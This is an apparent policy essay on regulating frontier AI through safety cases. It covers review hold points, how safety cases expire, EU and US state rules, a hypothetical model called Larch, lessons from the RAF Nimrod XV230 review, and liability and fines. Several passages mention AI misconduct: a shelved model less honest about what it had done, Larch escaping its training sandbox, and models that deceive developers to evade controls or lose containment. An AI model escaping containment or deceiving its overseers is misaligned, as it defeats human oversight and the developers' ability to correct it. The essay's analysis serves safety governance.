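Delay does the most harm at this stage, because the developer loses sales in its most profitable months and the public waits for a useful product. But a failed review needn't waste the whole investment. Although the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, thezvi reports.

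If a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers set during training), the review before release is the last one that can prevent harm, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The safety case would have to cover everything those people might later do to the model, including removing its safeguards.

### Reviewing a model that does not exist yet

A fair criticism of early review is that reviewers must assess a model before it has been trained. Forecasts of what a model will be able to do are often wrong, so a reviewer who relies on them may block a harmless training run or approve a dangerous one. People could also later mistake approval of the training plan for approval of the model.

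This is a strong objection to a single early verdict, but a regulator can set several hold points, as Britain's does for nuclear reactors, and ask for a different argument at each. Before training, the developer would only have to show that its security and containment are adequate for the most capable model that training might plausibly produce. Partway through, it would show that the checkpoints are no more capable than forecast and that the sandbox has contained them. It would not have to show that the model is safe for the public until the model is finished.

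In August, OpenAI similarly kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. A reviewer of the large run would then have had evidence from existing models.

Hold points need triggers, and choosing them is difficult. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Developers can track perplexity throughout training, but a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily good at breaking into computers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal also doesn't specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

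Too many hold points would severely delay new models. If a developer releases a model every six months, five reviews of three weeks each would add 15 weeks, more than half the time between releases. Reviewers could do most of their reading while training continues, and make the developer wait only when the next step gives the model more capability, more access or more users than the last review covered. The most valuable hold points are therefore probably the start of reinforcement learning with tools and the start of internal use.

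### How a safety case goes out of date

After release, a developer can keep selling the same model under the same name while its safety case stops being true. Five kinds of change can do this:

- **New tools.** A model that only answers questions may fail a hacking test that it would pass with a web browser and a place to run code.
- **Further training.** An update meant to improve programming can also improve a model's ability to find security flaws.
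- **Failed safeguards.** Somebody may find a reliable way around a filter, or the staff who answer alerts may fall behind.
- **Wider access.** If one user in a million is a capable criminal, a release to 100 vetted users will probably include none, while a release to 100 million will include about 100.
- **Incidents.** An attack may show that the model can do something the safety case said it couldn't.

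A model can also become more dangerous without any action by its developer, because users keep finding better ways to prompt it and connect it to other software. For this reason, OpenAI treats the results of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. A safety case that relies on such a test needs a margin for later gains in capability, and the developer needs to know when those gains have used it up.

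The best expiry conditions for a safety case are ones an outsider could check, such as a date, an amount of compute or a test score. A condition like "We will update the case if risks change materially" leaves the judgement to the developer, who would rather avoid the work of updating it.

### What the rules require, and by when

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind the largest developers directly.

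| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | By the time it goes on the market, with up to 15 business days to complete an interim version | By the time of release, including for a substantially modified model | Largely as in California |
| Updates | When the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | No fixed interval for a model's report; yearly review of the company's framework, with material changes published within 30 days | Largely as in California |
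| First report of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Internal use | Risk assessment covers the model's whole life, but the duties concern models meant for the EU market | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Largely as in California |

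Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed to the six-month reassessment in Europe and must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. This is the closest any of the three comes to setting an expiry date for a safety case.

The definition of an incident matters more than the number of days allowed, although New York's deadline looks much stricter than California's. California's categories mostly require injury, death or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack may not have qualified. The most likely category would have been one for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but that also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

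Mowshowitz would count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. He suggests this for OpenAI's guidelines, but it would improve the laws too. A blocked escape gives a regulator useful warning without harming anyone. The definition would need a limit, since a developer that deliberately provokes bad behaviour in tests could otherwise file thousands of reports a week.

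### One model from training to a year after release

Suppose a developer large enough for all three sets of rules to apply trains a model called Larch with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It later writes a safety case like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched, arguing that Larch is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The case allows for a year's expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with up to 10% of the original computing, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

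**Training begins in January 2027.** The only safety case so far is for the training run, not for Larch itself. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training the model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York do not require developers to report individual training runs.

In April, during reinforcement learning, a copy of Larch escapes its sandbox and reaches another machine on the company's network. It harms nobody, but the safety case for the training run included the claim that the sandbox would hold, so that case has failed. The developer probably doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company. If Larch had deceived the company to get out, and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer would have to tell California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours.

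**In June, staff start using Larch.** The developer needs a new argument because Larch can now read internal code. The developer's next regular filing to California's emergency office includes a summary of any assessment of the risks.

In September, the developer releases the model, and the inability case holds. The developer sends its model report to the EU's AI Office and publishes the reports that the two states require.

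In December, Larch gets a tool that lets it run code for hours without supervision. The developer repeats its tests and gets scores it had not expected until the following summer. The safety case still holds, but in three months Larch has used up most of the margin that was expected to last a year. The margin is the amount Larch can improve before the case no longer holds, so the date it runs out can only be estimated.

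In March 2028 the developer updates the model a second time, with extra training that uses 10²⁵ operations, or 5% of the original training total. An earlier round used 1.2 × 10²⁵, or 6%. Each is under the limit, but together they come to 11%, and the safety case has expired. In Europe the developer should revise its model report if the training has undermined the reasons for accepting the risk. The two states would expect a new report only if the updated model counts as substantially modified. The expiry itself triggers no duty in either state, because neither requires a safety case.

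In June, a gang uses Larch to shut down a French hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The attack was beyond what the developer had said Larch could do, so even a renewed inability case would be false, and the developer would have to argue from its safeguards instead. Under the Code, the developer must report the death within ten days of learning that Larch was involved. It probably has no duty to report in California or New York, since one death is far below their threshold for catastrophic harm and the model was following its user's instructions.

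Around September, a year after release, the original safety case would need replacing even if none of this had happened, because prompting and scaffolding would have improved enough to use up its margin.

A regulator's options at each event depend on which of the four positions the law follows:

| Event | Review run by the company | Licensed private reviewers | Regulator that can refuse | Disclosure and courts |
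|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Ask to see the plan | Require a licensed review, if the law covers training | Withhold consent, if this is a hold point | Check any notice the law requires |
| Agent escapes | Ask what happened | Investigate whether the reviewer missed a clear fault | Keep the run stopped until it accepts a new case | Demand records, or seek a court order if others are at risk |
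| Internal use | Read what the company volunteers | Require a pass first, if the law covers internal use | Withhold consent, or limit what Larch may reach | Read the summary and act if it is false |
| Release | Offer to test the model | Require a pass, or reward one with legal protection | Withhold consent | Penalise missing or false reports |
| New tool | Ask for the new test results | Require the reviewer to look again | Require consent for the tool | Ask whether a new report is due |
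| Training passes 10% | Ask for a new case | Discipline a reviewer that leaves its pass in place | Treat its consent as lapsed | Act if public claims have become false |
| Hospital attack | Ask for changes | Inspect the reviewer, and suspend it if it was careless | Restrict or withdraw the model | Sue, or seek an order changing the company's practices |
| One year after release | Ask for a new case | Require a fresh review | Refuse to renew consent without a new case | Check that published claims are still true |

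The March expiry is the easiest of these events to miss, because the developer made two modest updates and nothing visibly went wrong. Even a regulator with the power to refuse could not act on it without knowing how much computing the developer had used for further training since the last accepted case. The regulator could require developers to report this total, which they should already have.

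## What should follow when a safety case is deficient, and who answers for it

A regulator's response to a deficient safety case should depend on what went wrong. The developer of Larch, whose case expired after two modest updates, could probably fix the problem with new tests and a new argument. A developer that had invented its test results would deserve a very different response.

### Five deficiencies and what each deserves

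| Deficiency | Example | First response | When to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case | A developer starts training agents with internet tools and has written nothing about containing them | Halt until a reviewer has examined a case | If the law required a case |
| Missing parts | The case covers cyberattacks but ignores biological weapons | Correct by a deadline; halt if the gap concerns a severe risk | If the developer ignores a warning |
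| Bad reasoning | The model refused 200 dangerous requests in English, so the developer concludes that it will refuse them in any language | Correct; halt if the conclusion depends on the error | Rarely, and only for reasoning that no competent engineer could have believed |
| False or withheld evidence | The monitor failed in 30 of 100 tests, and the developer reports only the other 70 | Halt, and recheck the rest of the evidence | Nearly always, if somebody did it knowingly |
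| Overtaken by events | A new tool lets the model pass hacking tests it used to fail | Update the case, and switch off the tool meanwhile | If the developer knew and carried on |

Whether to halt depends on how dangerous the system might be now, while punishment depends on what people knew and did. For example, a bug in a scoring script can produce false evidence without anyone lying. The developer should still halt, because nobody knows whether the model is safe, but does not deserve a fine.

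Deliberate falsification also undermines the rest of the developer's evidence. A reviewer who reran three of ten tests and trusted the developer on the other seven no longer has a reason to trust those seven results.

Bad reasoning is the hardest of the five to punish fairly, because a reviewer who reports an error may be mistaken. Fines for it would also encourage developers to copy whatever argument passed last time, even if a new model needed a different one.

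### Bad arguments that do no harm, and good ones that fail

If releasing a model on a hopeless safety case has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, about 99 out of 100 developers who do it will cause none. A regulator that waited for harm before acting would leave nearly all of them alone. Regulators should therefore judge a safety case on what the developer knew at the time of release, and require a better one if it is deficient, even if the model has behaved well so far.

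A disaster can also follow a careful argument. If a regulator accepts a one in a thousand risk of disaster for each of 500 releases, there is a 39% chance of at least one disaster even if every safety case is correct. A disaster is still evidence against the case that preceded it. If investigators had thought there was a 90% chance that the risk was one in a thousand and a 10% chance that it was one in fifty, then after a disaster they should put the chance that it was one in fifty at 69%.

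The right response to a deficient safety case is to halt the system and any others that rely on the same argument, and investigate. If the developer was careful and honest, it shouldn't be punished, but the law could still make it compensate any victims because it profited from the release.

Years without an accident can also make people stop looking for danger, as they did with the Nimrod.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

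On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the wider causes and concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Engineers had introduced the design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

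The Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of the errors:

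| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
| Equipment in that part of the aircraft would detect and suppress a fire | There was no such equipment there |
| The duct carried hot air only while the engines were starting | It routinely did so throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducting cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was absent from some parts |
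| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

BAE had also left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed XV230. According to the review, BAE deliberately didn't disclose the scale of these gaps when it handed over the work. The ministry's team then rated the fatal hazard "tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off BAE's reports without reading any of them.

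Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the staff at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed, so those who might have corrected its claims about the duct and the leaks had no chance to do so.

The Nimrod safety case had four of the five deficiencies, all except the absence of a case. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Having the document may have been worse than having none, because it let everyone believe that somebody else had checked.

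### Whom the review named

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name. His test was whether their conduct fell below what he could reasonably have expected "given their rank, roles and responsibilities" (quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*). The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* summarises his findings.

Five worked for the ministry. General Sir Sam Cowan set a target of cutting support costs by 20%, and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger kept it. Haddon-Cave thought both should have considered the consequences more carefully. He found that Group Captain George Baber, who led the project team, had failed to make safety his first priority. Wing Commander Michael Eagles had delegated the safety case to Frank Walsh, a civilian without the experience to manage it. Haddon-Cave criticised Walsh for covering up mistakes, but said he should never have been in that position.

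Haddon-Cave criticised three BAE employees. He held Chris Lowe, the chief airworthiness engineer, most responsible for poor planning and execution. He found that Richard Oldfield, the task leader, had not been open about the gaps, and that Eric Prince, the flight systems manager, had been willing to mislead the customer. He also found that Martyn Mahy of QinetiQ had signed off or approved reports without reading them, and that Mahy's colleague Colin Blagrove had failed to prevent an improper sign-off.

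BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The defence secretary apologised in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009). The ministry paid the widows £15 million, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011).

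Despite that headline, Baber never faced a court martial. Owen reports in *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* that RAF investigators told one victim's parents there was no realistic prospect of convicting him. The investigators also said that nearly everyone they approached had refused to give a statement.

### What changed after Nimrod

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The authority itself was the main result. It opened in April 2010 as an independent regulator of military flying and had 250 staff by 2014, according to AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014). Its technical director told AIN that industry could no longer be the only party that understood whether an aircraft was fit to fly.

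The ministry also created "duty holders", senior operators who bear "personal legal responsibility" for safe operation (quoted in Atherton, 2014). FlightGlobal's *UK Military Aviation Authority boss outlines safety* describes a chain of duty holders from the heads of the three armed services down to the commanders of individual stations. If there is an accident, it should already be clear who had accepted the risk.

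Haddon-Cave hoped that renaming safety cases "risk cases" would stop authors from assuming that the system was safe, but the government rejected the proposal. According to the authority's manual, its audits still found safety cases poorly understood after the reforms, especially when the forces were buying new aircraft.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. For AI, this supports having developers write the cases and involve the engineers who run the agents every day. It does not support letting developers review the cases too, since a large part of the Nimrod failure was that the independent adviser did not do its job.

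### The developer and the executive who signs

The developer should answer first for its safety case, because it knows the most, makes the money and can fix the fault. A regulator's approval shouldn't excuse the developer if it withheld evidence the regulator needed. But a fine on a company falls mostly on its shareholders, and it may not affect the person who overruled the safety team, especially if that person has already left with a bonus.

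That is the argument for making one executive sign. American law already requires chief executives to certify company accounts, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. An AI executive could reasonably certify that the safety case includes every test result known to count against it, because that is a factual claim the executive can have staff check. Certifying that the model is safe would be much less useful, since careful executives might refuse to sign a statement that careless ones would sign readily.

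The signatory must have enough authority to delay the launch and pay for more tests. Otherwise companies will find a junior employee to take the blame, as could easily have happened to Walsh. Haddon-Cave was right to criticise the more senior officers who set the budget, though he had to reconstruct their part in the failure years later.

### The board

Directors should answer for failing to make sure that bad news reaches them, even though they can't check a biology evaluation themselves. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. A 2019 ruling let such a case proceed against the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021.

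Insurers paid the Boeing settlement, and the money went to the company rather than to the families of the dead. These lawsuits are also hard to win if the board had some reporting system, even a poor one. The threat of one may therefore persuade a board to set up a safety committee without ensuring that the committee asks difficult questions. A law could require more, for example that directors read the strongest internal objection to a safety case before they approve a release.

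### The outside reviewer and the regulator

An outside reviewer should answer for skipping the work or misdescribing it. QinetiQ's conduct would easily fail that test. A reviewer who read everything, explained what it couldn't examine and reached a reasonable conclusion should not be penalised if that conclusion was wrong. Few organisations can review frontier models, and fewer would try if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. An unpaid assessor with a few weeks of limited access would be foolish to accept that risk. The penalty for careless work could instead be a modest fine and, where reviewers are licensed, loss of the licence.

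Regulators rarely face liability for their mistakes. American law generally prevents people from suing the federal government over decisions that involve policy judgement. This is reasonable, because a regulator that feared lawsuits over every approval would probably approve very little. But a regulator protected from lawsuits has to be accountable in other ways, by publishing its reasons and submitting to independent inquiries when something goes wrong. The Nimrod case shows the danger of letting the organisation that needs an aircraft also judge its safety. A government that wants a model for its own intelligence agencies could face the same conflict of interest.

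### What a safe harbour rewards

A safe harbour, such as the one in Fathom's plan, protects developers from some legal liability if they meet a condition. Whether this encourages developers to take care depends almost entirely on what the condition requires.

Suppose a developer expects a model to cost it $200 million in lawsuits, and could reduce that to $120 million by spending $50 million on a better safeguard. Without legal protection, the safeguard is worth buying because it saves the developer $80 million in liability. If passing an audit removes all liability, and the developer can pass without the safeguard, it has no financial reason to buy it. Even an audit that only halves liability would reduce the saving to $40 million, less than the safeguard costs.

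If the auditor refuses to pass the developer without the safeguard, the developer buys it and also gets legal protection. A safe harbour could therefore reward care if it depends on a review of the argument, but it would mostly reward paperwork if it required only a document and a signature. BAE and the ministry could have met that weaker requirement, because the Nimrod had a safety case that an independent adviser had signed off.

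A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, leans towards accepting paperwork as compliance. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would be treated as complying with one of the bill's provisions if it agreed to be bound by European safety requirements or made a certain kind of agreement with a federal agency. The European requirements are substantive, but a developer can agree to them much more easily than it can meet them.

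California has a narrower protection that works better. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) bans false statements but, like the Illinois law, exempts those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A broader safe harbour could set the same condition, and lapse when the safety case expires or if the developer has withheld evidence.

### Punishing people who report their own mistakes

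Suppose a developer discovers that its safety case contains a false claim. If it tells the regulator, it will pay a $10 million fine. If it keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of being caught and paying the same fine, so silence costs it $1 million on average. Reporting would be the better choice only if the fine for concealment exceeded $100 million.

A regulator can change this by penalizing developers much less for faults they report themselves. American aviation has done so for decades. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was a crime. The Nimrod investigations also suggest that the threat of punishment makes people less forthcoming. Haddon-Cave, who couldn't bring charges against anyone, obtained a detailed account of what went wrong, while the RAF police mostly met with silence.

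SB 53 gets part of this right. It penalises developers for failing to report a serious incident, but not for the incident itself, and it exempts the reports from the state's public records law. But developers may still worry about how the state will use what they disclose. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own count of the times it lost control of its agents. The state can hardly ignore that count, but using it in a lawsuit may make other companies less willing to keep track of such incidents.

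Forgiveness for problems that developers report themselves should have limits. A developer that reports the same broken monitor three times without fixing it has been honest but has also knowingly left people at risk.

### How faults come to light

Reviewers, incident reports and victims will reveal some faults, but employees are often the best source of information about false or withheld evidence. A safety case with its bad results removed can look sound to an outsider, but the engineer who ran the missing tests knows that they existed.

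Whistleblower protection also makes concealment less attractive. In the example above, if this protection raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 40%, a fine of just over $25 million for concealment would make reporting the better choice.

SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. They may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that whistleblowers get monthly updates on the investigation, and that companies must remind relevant staff of their rights every year. Employees who suffer retaliation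 can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

The new protections have some large gaps. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a problem may have to rely on older, more general laws. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections, although developers may use contractors to test models or label data. The list of people an employee may tell also doesn't mention outside assessors. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had been working in that area, whatever the merits of their dismissal.

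Illinois also requires confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the main differences between the Illinois law and the other state laws. An internal channel helps when senior managers don't know about a fault, but if they ordered staff to conceal it, the employee needs a regulator who will act on the report.

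### What the laws charge

The table shows the maximum fines for a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover, excluding penalties under any other laws the developer may have broken.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | What can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1.2 billion, or 3% | Intentional or negligent breach of the developer's duties, including the duty to reduce systemic risk; misleading the Commission or disobeying its orders |
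| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | Missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents, or breaking its own safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% | Largely as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% | Largely as in California, with an audit duty from 2028 |

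The California Legislature's *California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) bases the penalty on the severity of the violation. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). McDermott writes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the bill gave private citizens no right to sue under it.

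California lawmakers considered much higher penalties. They cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the failed SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

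The laws also cover different deficiencies. All four can punish false statements in some circumstances. Only the European law seems able to punish bad reasoning directly, because a developer that reasons badly may fail in its duty to reduce the risk. Under the state laws, a developer that makes a weak argument honestly is mostly safe from penalties unless it violates its own framework. That exception gives developers a reason to promise less, because a framework that requires a full safety case before every training run exposes the developer to fines that a vaguer one would avoid.

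### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule:

fine × chance of paying > gain

Suppose the developer with $40 billion of turnover has a new model that will earn $10 million of profit a day. Its safety case has a serious gap that would take 60 days to fix. Releasing the model straight away would earn an extra $600 million.

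The maximum European fine is $1.2 billion, so it deters this release only if the developer thinks the chance of paying it is above 50%. If the chance is 20%, the expected fine is $240 million, and the developer still gains $360 million by not waiting. The fine would have to exceed $3 billion, or 7.5% of turnover, to make waiting worthwhile at that probability. With the same 20% chance, the existing maximum would deter an early release only if it were no more than 24 days early.

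The state fines hardly affect the calculation. If California, New York and Illinois each imposed their maximum fine for one first violation, the total would be $3 million. At a 20% chance of having to pay, the expected cost is $600,000, which the model earns in about an hour and a half. A state could raise the total by counting many violations, but even if payment were certain, it would need 600 violations at $1 million each to match the gain.

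This is too pessimistic about companies, because they also care about their reputation and some executives would refuse to release an unsafe model regardless of the profit. But it is too optimistic about how well fines deter. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a fine paid after three years of appeals costs less than the same amount paid today. The state penalties are probably large enough to make a large developer file its reports on time, but they are far too small to stop it from releasing a valuable model early.

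### Orders to correct, stop or withdraw

An order to hold back the model for 60 days would remove the whole $600 million gain without anyone having to estimate the right fine. Unlike a fine, it would also protect the public while the developer fixed the gap. The order works best before release, if the regulator knows about the model in time.

An order deters developers less once the model is on sale. If the regulator has the model withdrawn after 30 days, the developer has made $300 million it would not have made by waiting. A court could make it give up those profits, but if only one offender in five is caught, breaking the rule still pays on average. The law therefore needs both an order to deal with the danger and a fine larger than the profits to deter other developers.

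Withdrawal can still be expensive. At $10 million a day, 120 days off the market would cost the developer as much as the maximum European fine. Customers would suffer too, especially hospitals or security teams that depend on the model. For a narrow fault, the regulator should use a narrower order, such as switching off the tool that made the safety case false. It should save full withdrawal for models that nobody can show to be safe in any important use, or for developers whose evidence it can no longer trust.

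The Commission can already order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, and California relied on older laws when it asked a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. The states could add a power to order corrections without creating a full licensing system. For the most urgent cases, they would also need an emergency power like the one Anthropic proposes. That power would have to come with a prompt court hearing, because a mistaken order could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks.
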